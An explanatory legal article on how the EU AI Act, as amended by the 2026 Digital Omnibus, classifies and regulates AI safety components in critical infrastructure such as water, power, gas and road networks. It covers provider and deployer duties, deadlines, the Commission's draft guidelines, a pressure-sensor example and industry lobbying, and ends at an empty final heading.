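# The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in critical infrastructure

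## What does the AI Act require of AI that helps run critical infrastructure?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties depend mostly on what a system is for, so far more of them apply to a model that protects a gas network against overpressure than to a similar model that sorts holiday photographs. The Act binds companies that sell AI systems in the EU or put them into service there, wherever they are based, and organisations in the EU that use such systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)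 gives the amended Act with the changes marked.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet a long list of requirements. The third carries only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The rest face no special requirements, and the Commission believes most AI poses limited or no risk.

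### Two routes into the high-risk class

An AI system can qualify as high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, and that law requires an outside assessment before sale. Annex I includes the laws on lifts, pressure equipment and gas appliances. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III under eight headings, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Critical infrastructure is point 2 on that list.

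Most duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. In infrastructure, the provider is typically an equipment maker or software firm, and the deployer is a water company, grid operator or road authority. A utility that builds a system for its own network is both. Under Article 25, a deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

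### The infrastructure entry

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems that their providers intend as "safety components" for managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, heating, gas or water. A safety component is, roughly, one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or one whose failure creates such danger. Point 2 therefore doesn't cover AI that has no safety role in a utility, such as a billing assistant. It also leaves out railways and civil aviation, because the Act leaves them largely to their own product laws.

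Recital 55, in the 2024 Act's explanatory preamble, gives two reasons for treating AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk. Its failure may endanger life and health on a large scale, and it may appreciably disrupt ordinary social and economic life. The Commission's overview mentions only the danger to life and health. This difference matters because a blackout can do great economic damage without injuring anyone, a case the Act's incident rules handle poorly.

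### What the provider must do

The provider starts with risk management under Article 9. It must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how they change under foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must repeat this throughout the system's life, using what it learns after sale. The provider must first design out risks where technically feasible, then add controls for those that remain, and finally inform the deployer and, where appropriate, train it. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk, so a maker of burst detectors initially decides for itself how many missed bursts are tolerable.

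Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also fit the place and function for which the provider intends the system. This is hard to meet in infrastructure, because one network may behave quite differently from another. If a system involves no training, the rules apply only to the test data.

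Before selling the system, the provider must also draw up technical documentation that lets an authority judge compliance (Article 11), and must keep it available for ten years. The system must record events automatically over its lifetime (Article 12) so that investigators can trace what it did. The provider must keep any logs under its control for at least six months.

Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers usable instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that may degrade its performance, its expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs. Under Article 14, the provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override it, and stop it in "a safe state". For a power grid or a water network, a safe state rarely means switched off, and the provider will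 have to work out what it is.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the system's accuracy figures in the instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to faults, for example through backups. The provider must also protect it against attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data or inputs crafted to cause an error. A system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that its declaration under that law covers them.

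Article 17 requires the provider to manage these duties through a quality management system. This consists of written procedures, in proportion to the size of the company, for design, testing, data handling, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers and staff. The provider then carries out a conformity assessment to formally demonstrate that the AI system meets the requirements. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking (the sign of compliance on European goods) and registers the system. A later substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

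After selling an AI system, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. If the provider has reason to think the system no longer complies with the Act, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system.

### What the deployer must do, and the fines

Under Article 26, a utility that uses a high-risk system must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and representative. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. As an employer, it must also tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses the system in the workplace.

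If the utility has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Suspending a component that protects a running network is harder than suspending a recruitment tool because the network needs a fallback, which a prudent utility will have in place before it signs the contract.

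The fine for breaching the main provider or deployer duties can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The Digital Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the small-business definition. The fine for giving an authority false or misleading answers can be up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The better-known maximum of €35 million or 7% applies only to banned practices.

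Article 99 lets each member state decide how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a city's water department may face a much smaller penalty than a private competitor, or none. Its list of breaches that carry a maximum fine of €15 million also omits the article on incident reporting, so a provider's fine for a late report depends largely on national law.

### Where infrastructure gets different treatment

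Providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure usually assess their own systems' compliance. Under Article 43(2), which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged, providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III follow an internal procedure with no outside body. Biometric systems, under point 1, can need an outside assessor. If an infrastructure system also falls under a product law in Section A of Annex I, such as the one on pressure equipment, the provider must instead follow that law's procedure, which may involve an outside assessor. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to infrastructure by delegated act, without a new law.

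The value of a self-assessment depends on what happens afterwards. Authorities can demand the documentation and training data, and the source code if other checks have proved insufficient. But for a typical infrastructure system, nobody outside the company has to look at any of this before the system goes live.

Providers must register most Annex III systems in a largely public EU database, but Article 49(5) has them register infrastructure systems at national level, probably for security, since a public list of the AI that protects power and water would interest attackers. A provider who concludes that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, and so is not high-risk, must still register it in the EU database, and the text makes no exception for infrastructure. Read literally, the Act therefore makes the less dangerous infrastructure systems public while keeping the more dangerous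 ones out of public view. Article 26(8) also forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. Applied literally, this would bar them from using any high-risk infrastructure system, though presumably no one will apply it that way.

Deployers of critical infrastructure systems do not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies and private providers of public services must make this assessment of a system's effects on people before using other Annex III systems, but Article 27(1) explicitly exempts point 2, which covers critical infrastructure. The exemption makes sense for a device that monitors pipes but is harder to defend for a system that decides which districts lose power first. The provider's own risk analysis must still cover safety and fundamental rights.

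National authorities still supervise AI that helps run critical infrastructure. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, exclusive authority over many systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, but Article 75(1) excludes infrastructure systems. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that national authorities should remain responsible in certain cases, particularly where specific sectoral supervision exists.

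Under Article 46, national authorities may also allow a system into service before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons that include protecting key infrastructure. This permission is temporary, and authorities may grant it only if they conclude that the system meets the substantive requirements.

The last difference is a stricter reporting deadline. Providers ordinarily have up to fifteen days to report a serious incident, but Article 73(3) allows only two for a "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". The period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. However, under Article 73(9), the AI Act requires providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The article does not list the laws that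 count as equivalent, so providers have to judge whether the two-day rule applies to them.

### A pressure sensor in a drinking-water network

Suppose a water utility buys an AI pressure sensor in March 2028. The device has learned the network's normal daily pressure pattern and raises an alarm when readings suggest a burst main or a drop that could draw dirty water in through leaks. The maker markets it as a way to protect public health. Because of that purpose, it meets the definition of a safety component, and Recital 55 lists water pressure monitoring as an example.

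The maker is the provider. Its risk analysis must cover both missed and false alarms, because operators learn to ignore a device that is often wrong. If it trained the model on data from a flat city, it must check whether those data suit a hilly one with several pressure zones. It tests the device, completes the file, signs the declaration and registers the model with the national authority. If the maker is outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there, and the importer must check that the assessment, documents and marking exist. Article 26 places no general duty on the utility to check these papers, but a sensible buyer will ask for them, along with accuracy figures for networks like its own.

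After buying the sensor, the utility installs it according to the instructions. It assigns control-room staff who understand the alarms and have the authority to disregard them, and it arranges to store the logs. At first, the sensor only gives warnings. The utility's engineers may later connect it to the valves so that it shuts mains without a human decision. If the maker didn't plan for that, the change is probably a substantial modification. The utility then becomes the provider and takes on all of the maker's duties, including conformity assessment.

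Suppose the sensor fails to signal a pressure collapse in one district, and several residents become seriously ill from the water. Once the utility connects the illness with the sensor, it must immediately tell the maker, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The maker must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the sensor caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than fifteen days after the utility made the connection. If a resident dies, the limit is ten days. If the utility cannot reach the maker, the utility must report the incident itself.

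The two-day limit would apply only if the disruption to the supply were both serious and irreversible. A main that a crew repairs within the week hardly fits that description. If the sensor's failure had cut off the district for three days without serious harm to health, property or the environment, there might be no "serious incident" to report under the Act. If the words carry their ordinary meaning, the two-day limit covers few of the failures that a utility is likely to see.

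The maker may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. It must investigate without delay, but it must tell the authority before altering the sensor in any way that could spoil a later inquiry into the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report and must notify the Commission immediately.

### The dates, and equipment already in service

The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk through product law. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but legislators postponed them mainly because standards and national authorities were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the law as partly in application, with full effect in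 2028. The article on incident reports formally began to apply in August 2026, but it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. Utilities already have one lighter duty. Since February 2025 they have had to attend to their staff's understanding of AI, which the Digital Omnibus softened to a duty to take supporting measures.

For systems on the market or in service before the relevant date, Article 111(2) applies the Act to providers and deployers only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. The Act does not define "public authority". The term clearly includes a city water department and excludes a private grid company, but it is arguable whether it includes a limited company owned by a city.

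The recitals of the Digital Omnibus widen the exemption by applying it to a system's type and model, so a single unit is enough to qualify. If our sensor maker had lawfully sold one unit in November 2027, it could still sell that model in 2035 with no assessment and no added duties, as long as the design stayed the same.

The exemption matters more for infrastructure than for chatbots, which vendors replace every few months. Pipes, substations and their control equipment often stay in place for decades, and operators dislike changing what works. A private utility could therefore run exempt AI well into the 2040s without the logs, accuracy figures or trained overseers that the Act requires for newer systems. The exemption also gives makers a reason to leave an old design alone, even where a better model would miss fewer burst pipes. Whether a system stays exempt depends largely on what counts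 as a significant change. Recital 177 of the 2024 Act treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment, but an exempt system never had that assessment.

### Standards and guidance

The requirements are general, and the EU relies on harmonised standards to turn them into engineering practice. A provider who follows such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act, and the presumption applies once a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal.

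The quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The cybersecurity standard is further behind. In mid-2026, the catalogue entry for the draft, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, listed it at the enquiry stage, when national members comment, with publication expected in January 2027. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had announced in October 2025 that a delayed AI standard could skip its final vote if the enquiry went well, with any comments held over for the next edition. They called this exceptional and temporary. First editions may therefore be published with known objections unresolved.

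The guidance on which systems are high-risk is also unfinished. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May, and that draft still seemed to be the latest version in early December. The compliance firm Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final text by the end of the year. The final text will not be legally binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the general part of the draft, leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice and says that separate guidelines will cover the requirements themselves.

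A provider of AI for critical infrastructure, such as the maker of a pressure sensor, can put its system on the market even if there is no standard to follow. It assesses its own compliance with or without a standard. If there is none, it must describe in its quality system how it plans to satisfy the Act, and then judge whether it has done so. Providers of biometric systems, by contrast, must use an outside assessor when they have no standard to follow.

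## Which systems count as safety components?

The high-risk duties for critical infrastructure apply only to AI that is a "safety component", and the provider initially decides whether its system is one. The Digital Omnibus rewrote the definition in July 2026, but the Commission's guidelines are still the draft from May, which is based on the old wording.

The system must also meet the Act's definition of AI, which requires it to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A relay that cuts a circuit at a fixed current makes no such inference. Much of the protective equipment in today's networks is therefore outside the Act entirely.

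### The amended definition

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The European Parliament and Council now define fulfilling a safety function as having the intended purpose of preventing or mitigating risks to the health and safety of people or property.

A maker has a good deal of control over the first alternative, since the intended purpose is the one it gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The second depends on how the system behaves and what it can affect. The European Commission's draft guidance on regulated products gives the example of AI that tunes the burner of a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, which is not a safety function, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could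 produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. Failure here includes missed alarms, false alarms, late outputs and gradual loss of accuracy. The danger must be more than theoretical, and inconvenience or purely financial loss doesn't count.

The Omnibus also added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which matter for infrastructure. Under Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), such a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a program that schedules a water company's pumps to save electricity would normally be excluded, but it would count as a safety component if a scheduling error could lower the pressure enough to draw dirty water into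 the pipes.

Article 6(1b) does not mention property, although Article 3(14) does. Suppose an AI system optimises the load on a transformer at an unstaffed site, and a failure of the system could burn out the transformer but hurt nobody. The definition in Article 3(14) seems to include the system, Article 6(1a) may exclude it, and Article 6(1b) does not clearly reverse that exclusion. Legislators may have used a shorter phrase for the same idea, but a provider could argue that they left property out on purpose.

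Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) start to apply to infrastructure on 2 December 2027, together with the high-risk duties. The amended Article 113 sets the date by type of system. For Annex III systems, it applies the whole section containing Article 6 from that day, apart from the paragraph on guidelines. The product-law route in Article 6(1) starts in August 2028. Article 6(1a) opens with the words "For the purposes of this Regulation", so it is not confined to products. The new wording of Article 3(14) has been in force since 27 July 2026.

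### The Commission's test for infrastructure

For critical infrastructure, the European Commission proposes a narrower test than the definition. It asks whether the AI directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would lead to physical harm or damage. Systems that merely inform, support, organise or optimise are out. The Commission would treat an AI system as a safety component only if it performs one of six functions:

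- monitoring the infrastructure to detect situations that may directly cause harm
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection, where neglect may directly cause harm
- preventing harm, for example by blocking a start-up when something looks abnormal
- controlling or limiting possible harm
- mitigating the consequences, for example by triggering a safe stop
- controlling or supervising another system that has a safety function

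The emphasis on direct protection comes from Recital 55 of the 2024 Act, but the recital is broader than the Commission's test. It describes components that directly protect either the physical integrity of infrastructure or the health and safety of persons and property. An AI system that detects poison in drinking water protects people but not the pipes, so it fits the recital more easily than the Commission's test.

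Under Recital 55, tools that serve only cybersecurity are not safety components. The Commission's examples include a decoy system that lures attackers and a program that looks for stolen passwords. This exclusion applies only to critical infrastructure. In regulated products, a cybersecurity component can be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

The Commission also wants providers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm if the AI failed. This is reasonable because an AI tool with an independent mechanical cut-off is less dangerous than one working alone. But the backup usually belongs to the utility, and the provider must classify the system before selling it. A provider with fifty customers may have to consider fifty different sets of backups.

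The critical infrastructure sectors exclude AI safety components in nuclear energy production, because the Commission takes its list of sectors from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law that leaves specifically nuclear matters to other rules. The parts of a nuclear plant that handle electricity could still be covered. Hydrogen production, storage and transmission are also excluded, as are oil pipelines and refineries. However, the Commission counts waste water as part of the supply of water, and district cooling as part of the supply of heating. A system outside all of these sectors may still be high-risk under product law.

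### The examples by sector

The table gives the Commission's main examples, some in shortened form.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Handling of trouble tickets; prediction of network load |
| Road traffic | Traffic lights that adjust to traffic; detection of heavy loads on weak bridges; live translation between drivers and the control centre | Traffic-flow analysis that changes nothing itself; predictive maintenance as one of several safeguards |
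| Water | Pressure sensor; prediction of sewer overflow that affects drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predictive maintenance of pipelines |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
| Electricity | Protection of a site's perimeter; anomaly detection that supports decisions on critical grid functions | Demand forecasts; outage warnings; imbalance forecasts; checks on meter installation |

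Some of these results are hard to reconcile with the test. The Commission excludes the patrol robots because they can detect problems but not intervene, yet detection is the first of the six safety functions, and a pressure sensor also only detects. The translation tool is included because it contributes to safe transport, although it looks like a supportive system. The Commission excludes components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties, but includes cameras and radar that guard an electricity site, presumably against third parties.

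The treatment of systems that infrastructure can function without is also inconsistent. The bridge monitor counts as a safety component even though nobody needs it to manage the bridge, and the Commission compares it to an emergency button. Predictive maintenance for roads does not count, partly because the road system can function without it. Recital 55 supports the first approach, since it describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function".

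### Three tools in one control room

A regional electricity grid operator that is a designated critical entity might buy three AI tools, only one of which is high-risk under the European Commission's draft. The high-risk tool is an anomaly detector, which looks for unusual patterns in grid data and supports decisions on distributing load, keeping the grid stable or shutting parts of it down. The other two are an outage warner, which predicts failures and alerts the control room so staff can switch loads in time, and an imbalance forecaster, which estimates mismatches between supply and demand, for example in fifteen-minute steps.

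The anomaly detector and the outage warning system work very similarly. Both read live data, detect problems and leave the decision to a person. Switching loads to avoid an outage is also a decision about load distribution, one of the critical functions that put the anomaly detector in scope.

One reason the Commission gives for excluding the outage warner is that it does not act by itself. But neither does the anomaly detector, and the Commission says in the same draft that human involvement does not affect whether a system falls within Annex III. The Commission also points out that a wrong warning creates no outage. That addresses false alarms, but missed alarms are the greater danger, particularly once staff rely on the tool, and the Commission's own account of failure for regulated products includes false negatives.

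The remaining reason is that the outage warner is one precaution among several and is not essential for safe operation. This could distinguish the two tools if automatic protection backed up the outage warner and nothing comparable backed up the anomaly detector. The draft describes no such difference, so a maker could probably describe the same product as either tool.

The draft also excludes a third kind of anomaly detection, whose output is used to plan later improvements to the grid. Excluding a tool that engineers consult weeks afterwards is reasonable. But the Commission justifies the exclusion partly by saying that an operator checks the anomalies and that the tool enriches decision-making, and both are equally true of the detector that is in scope.

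The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast from the imbalance forecaster could mislead the grid operator and market participants, affect the grid's stability and so disrupt the electricity supply. It still classifies the forecaster as not high-risk because it sees no direct link between the system and potential harm.

This result fits the Commission's test, but it is less clear that it fits the law. The test in Article 3(14) is whether failure endangers people or property, and in Article 6(1b) it is whether failure would endanger health and safety. The word "directly" appears in neither article. It comes from Recital 55, and a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. The Commission admits a system only if it performs one of the six safety functions, which in effect drops the second half of the definition, the part about failure, for infrastructure. AI that tunes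 one household's gas burner can then be a safety component because a fault could be deadly, while AI that optimises the gas network supplying a whole city cannot.

The Commission does not interpret directness strictly either. One of its high-risk road examples is a traffic control system that communicates with drivers and gives some of them priority. The Commission lists gridlock that obstructs ambulances among the dangers of a malfunction. A blackout that stops medical equipment in people's homes causes harm at least as directly.

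Some limit is clearly necessary, because almost any error in an electricity system might contribute to an outage somewhere, and the rules would otherwise extend to weather forecasts and price models. The Commission is probably right about ordinary imbalance forecasts, because reserves and automatic controls normally compensate for errors before anyone is in danger. But that depends on the grid, and it should be possible to show that it isn't true of a particular one. If a forecast automatically controlled dispatch on a grid with little reserve capacity, Article 6(1b) could well apply.

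The final guidelines will have to address Article 6(1b), which did not exist when the Commission published the draft. Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them will need to document its reasons. A provider that agrees with the draft would be prudent to do the same. The maker of a tool that warns of outages can cite the Commission's example, but it should also record what happens on its customers' grids when the tool misses an outage.

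### Why the Article 6(3) exemption seldom helps

A provider whose system does fall under Annex III can still escape the high-risk class through Article 6(3). The system must meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
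- it performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

These conditions suit office work. The European Commission's examples include sorting school applications by grade and detecting duplicate documents, where the system does not materially influence a decision. A safety component in a water or power network is meant to influence what happens next, whether it closes a valve or tells an operator that a main has burst. The Commission says that a tool that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation is not merely preparatory, and that a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by adding a human to the process. It also finds that the fire alarm in the cloud centre meets none of the conditions.

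The Commission also reads the exemption's conditions narrowly. It would assess linked components as one system, so a provider could not qualify by splitting a safety system into modules that look harmless on their own. Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), cautions that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

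An infrastructure tool that met one of the four conditions for exemption would rarely be a safety component. Its maker would do better to argue that the tool is not a safety component, because a system outside Annex III needs no exemption and no registration.

### Does the user have to be a designated critical entity?

The European Commission adds a condition that greatly reduces the number of systems covered. It considers an infrastructure system high-risk only if the user is a critical entity, meaning an organisation that a member state has formally identified under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. A pressure sensor could therefore be high-risk in a city but not in a town, if the state has designated only the city's water company.

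The text of the law does not appear to require this. Point 2 is headed "Critical infrastructure", but its wording uses "critical" only before "digital infrastructure". Article 3(62) of the AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Directive, where the term means an asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for providing an essential service. This definition does not depend on the owner's legal status.

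The Directive separately defines "critical entity" as an organisation that a member state has identified. Legislators could have referred to that definition in the AI Act but did not. One of the Directive's criteria for designating an organisation is the location of its critical infrastructure. The infrastructure must therefore be critical before the designation, so the designation can hardly be what makes it critical.

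The Commission's only argument for its reading is the cross-reference, but there are also practical reasons for it. The list of essential services is long and includes buying natural gas and aggregating electricity demand. Without a further condition, the rules could apply to the waterworks of a small village. Member states designate organisations where an incident would be significantly disruptive, which matches Recital 55's concern with large-scale harm. Limiting the rules to these organisations may be sensible, but the legislators did not write that limit into the Act. If the Court of Justice disagreed with the Commission, the duties would have applied all along to utilities without a designation and to their suppliers.

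The condition also creates a problem for providers, who must classify a system before they sell it, even though a customer may be unwilling to reveal that it is a critical entity. The Commission answers that customers don't have to reveal their status. Providers may choose to meet the high-risk requirements whoever their customers are, and a designated utility can require compliance in its tender or contract without giving the reason. The Commission adds that infrastructure operators already buy equipment under confidentiality terms.

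This may work commercially, but it doesn't tell a provider whether the law requires it to comply. The European Commission gives a better answer in the general part of the draft, where it says that a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. On that principle, a maker that offers a safety-related pressure sensor to water companies in general also intends it for designated ones, and must treat it as high-risk.

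The critical-entity condition would then mainly help utilities that build AI for their own networks, since they know whether they have been designated as critical entities. It could also help a maker that consistently limits its product to customers without that designation. A designated utility that used such a product anyway would arguably have changed the product's intended purpose, and would therefore become its provider.

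## Who has tried to change the scope and the timetable?

The Commission's original 2021 proposal treated AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk. According to Digital Watch's *The AI Act’s fine line on critical infrastructure*, it covered road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. All of these are still in point 2 of Annex III. Since then, legislators and lobbyists have argued over what to add, what "safety component" should mean and when the duties should begin.

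### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 law

Members of the European Parliament worked on a plan to treat road, rail and air traffic separately from the supply networks. In May 2022, members of its transport committee proposed an amendment adding air and railway traffic to the recital on infrastructure (Parltrack, 2022). The committee's draft opinion, the European Parliament's *AIA TRAN Rule 56 Opinion Draft* (2022), instead argued that each mode of transport already had its own safety law, which should sometimes prevail over general AI rules.

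The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in December 2022. It added critical digital infrastructure to the list, according to JD Supra. It also tried to keep the entry narrow. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that only safety components guaranteeing the integrity of critical infrastructure would count as high-risk.

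Parliament adopted its own amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that Parliament grouped critical digital infrastructure with the supply networks. Parliament also wanted providers that saw no significant risk in their listed systems to be able to seek an exemption by sending the national authority a reasoned notification.

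The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE supported the test but opposed the notification requirement. In *AI Act trilogues* (2023), it asked legislators to let providers document their reasoning instead, arguing that notifications would cause uncertainty and delay. The 2024 Act largely did this. Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment, but also to register the system.

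The final infrastructure entry was a single list that included digital infrastructure but left out rail and air traffic. Recital 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, links the new digital infrastructure item to point 8 of the annex to the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. That point includes data centres, cloud services and public telecoms networks.

### What operators and suppliers asked for

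Telecoms operators had objected to the approach from the start. The *ETNO-GSMA position paper* (2021) on the Commission's proposal argued that a fixed list ignores context. ETNO, which represents European telecoms companies, and the GSMA, which represents mobile operators worldwide, wanted the classification to depend on what a system decides, which methods it uses and how transparent it is. They also doubted that any data set could be "free of errors and complete", which the final Act requires only as far as possible.

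While legislators were debating digital infrastructure, GSMA and ETNO (2023) told BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators, that operators' AI should not generally be high-risk. They said it mostly optimised network performance, often under human supervision, and that telecoms law already covered network security and integrity. That description fits traffic planning, but a tool that only optimises performance would usually fall outside the high-risk entry anyway, so such tools are a weak reason for leaving out the whole sector.

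Once digital infrastructure was in the law, the operators turned to the definition. In October 2025, Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) asked the Commission to define "safety component" more precisely. (Connect Europe is ETNO under a new name.) For digital infrastructure and radio equipment, they wanted to exclude components designed solely to prevent any of three kinds of harm:

- indirect or consequential damage
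- non-physical damage, such as infringements of rights
- damage caused by third parties

They also wanted a clear separation between safety and cybersecurity, which several EU laws already cover. They argued that without it, the high-risk duties could discourage operators from using AI to defend their networks. Recital 55 already addresses much of this concern for critical infrastructure, but it doesn't cover radio equipment that is high-risk because of product law.

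Excluding indirect damage would have had the greatest effect. A telephone network that stops working rarely injures anyone directly. People are harmed because they cannot call an ambulance, or because another service depended on the connection. If such indirect harm did not count, few telecoms systems other than fire protection and similar site equipment could be safety components.

The electricity industry association Eurelectric (2025) made a similar request in July 2025, in response to a Commission consultation. It wanted the high-risk class to cover only AI that directly affects safety components in electricity supply, leaving out "supportive or peripheral algorithms". It said a broad reading would add compliance work without adding safety. It also warned that documentation and logging could ruin the business case for some tools, and that companies without the resources to comply might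 shut down useful algorithms. The warning is plausible for a small tool with a small benefit, but Eurelectric's summary gives no costs or examples.

In road transport, ERTICO, a public-private partnership for intelligent transport systems, welcomed the narrower definition after it became law in 2026. It said the definition clearly distinguishes route optimisation and driver comfort from safety-critical controls. ERTICO's summary omits the exception in Article 6(1b) for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a traffic-management supplier that relied on it alone could misclassify its product.

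### The appeals for more time

Business groups wanted a longer timetable well before the standards were late. DIGITALEUROPE asked for a 48-month transition in 2023, but the 2024 Act gave Annex III systems 24 months. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause.

*Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, a paper from German industry, asked for at least 24 more months and a "stop-the-clock" mechanism that would link the duties to the availability of standards. It argued that companies cannot build compliance around standards that do not exist. In a second paper, from December 2025, Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) asked for one year between the publication of standards and guidelines and the start of the duties. They also wanted August 2028 as the start date for both Annex III systems and regulated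 products.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Under the proposal, the duties for Annex III systems would start six months after the Commission confirmed that enough support, such as standards or guidelines, was available, and on 2 December 2027 at the latest. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus EAIF Statement* welcomed the delay as meeting a long-standing demand from start-ups.

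### How the member states and Parliament changed the proposal

In the Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (12 February 2026), the member states fixed the start dates for the duties at the latest dates in the Commission's proposal. This gave companies certainty, because the duties could no longer start earlier if the standards were ready.

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) gives some of the governments' reasons. Ireland considered fixed dates essential for legal certainty. Denmark agreed, and wanted the relevant guidance at least six months before the rules applied. Finland opposed additions, such as new bans, that could delay the law until close to August 2026, when the original duties would have started. Estonia asked the drafters to specify the "implementation challenges" behind the amendments, since anyone who had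 not worked with the Act would find the text hard to follow.

According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Parliament proposed changing the definition of a safety component to exclude AI features used purely for convenience, automation or optimisation, unless their failure created actual safety risks. The Council's position had no equivalent, and neither the Commission's proposal nor the February text changed the definition.

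The Council adopted its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026 and Parliament its position on 26 March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). They reached agreement in May. Parliament's exclusion and its exception became Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b), and the two institutions also rewrote the definition. The regulation took effect six days before the original deadline for infrastructure systems.

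In recital 7, the European Parliament and Council say they changed the definition of a safety component because the old one did not let providers determine whether a system qualified, and because it risked making more systems high-risk than the Act's risk-based approach justified. The first reason is hard to dispute. The second depends on how authorities would have applied the old definition, which they had not yet begun to do.

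### The machinery change and the unions' objection

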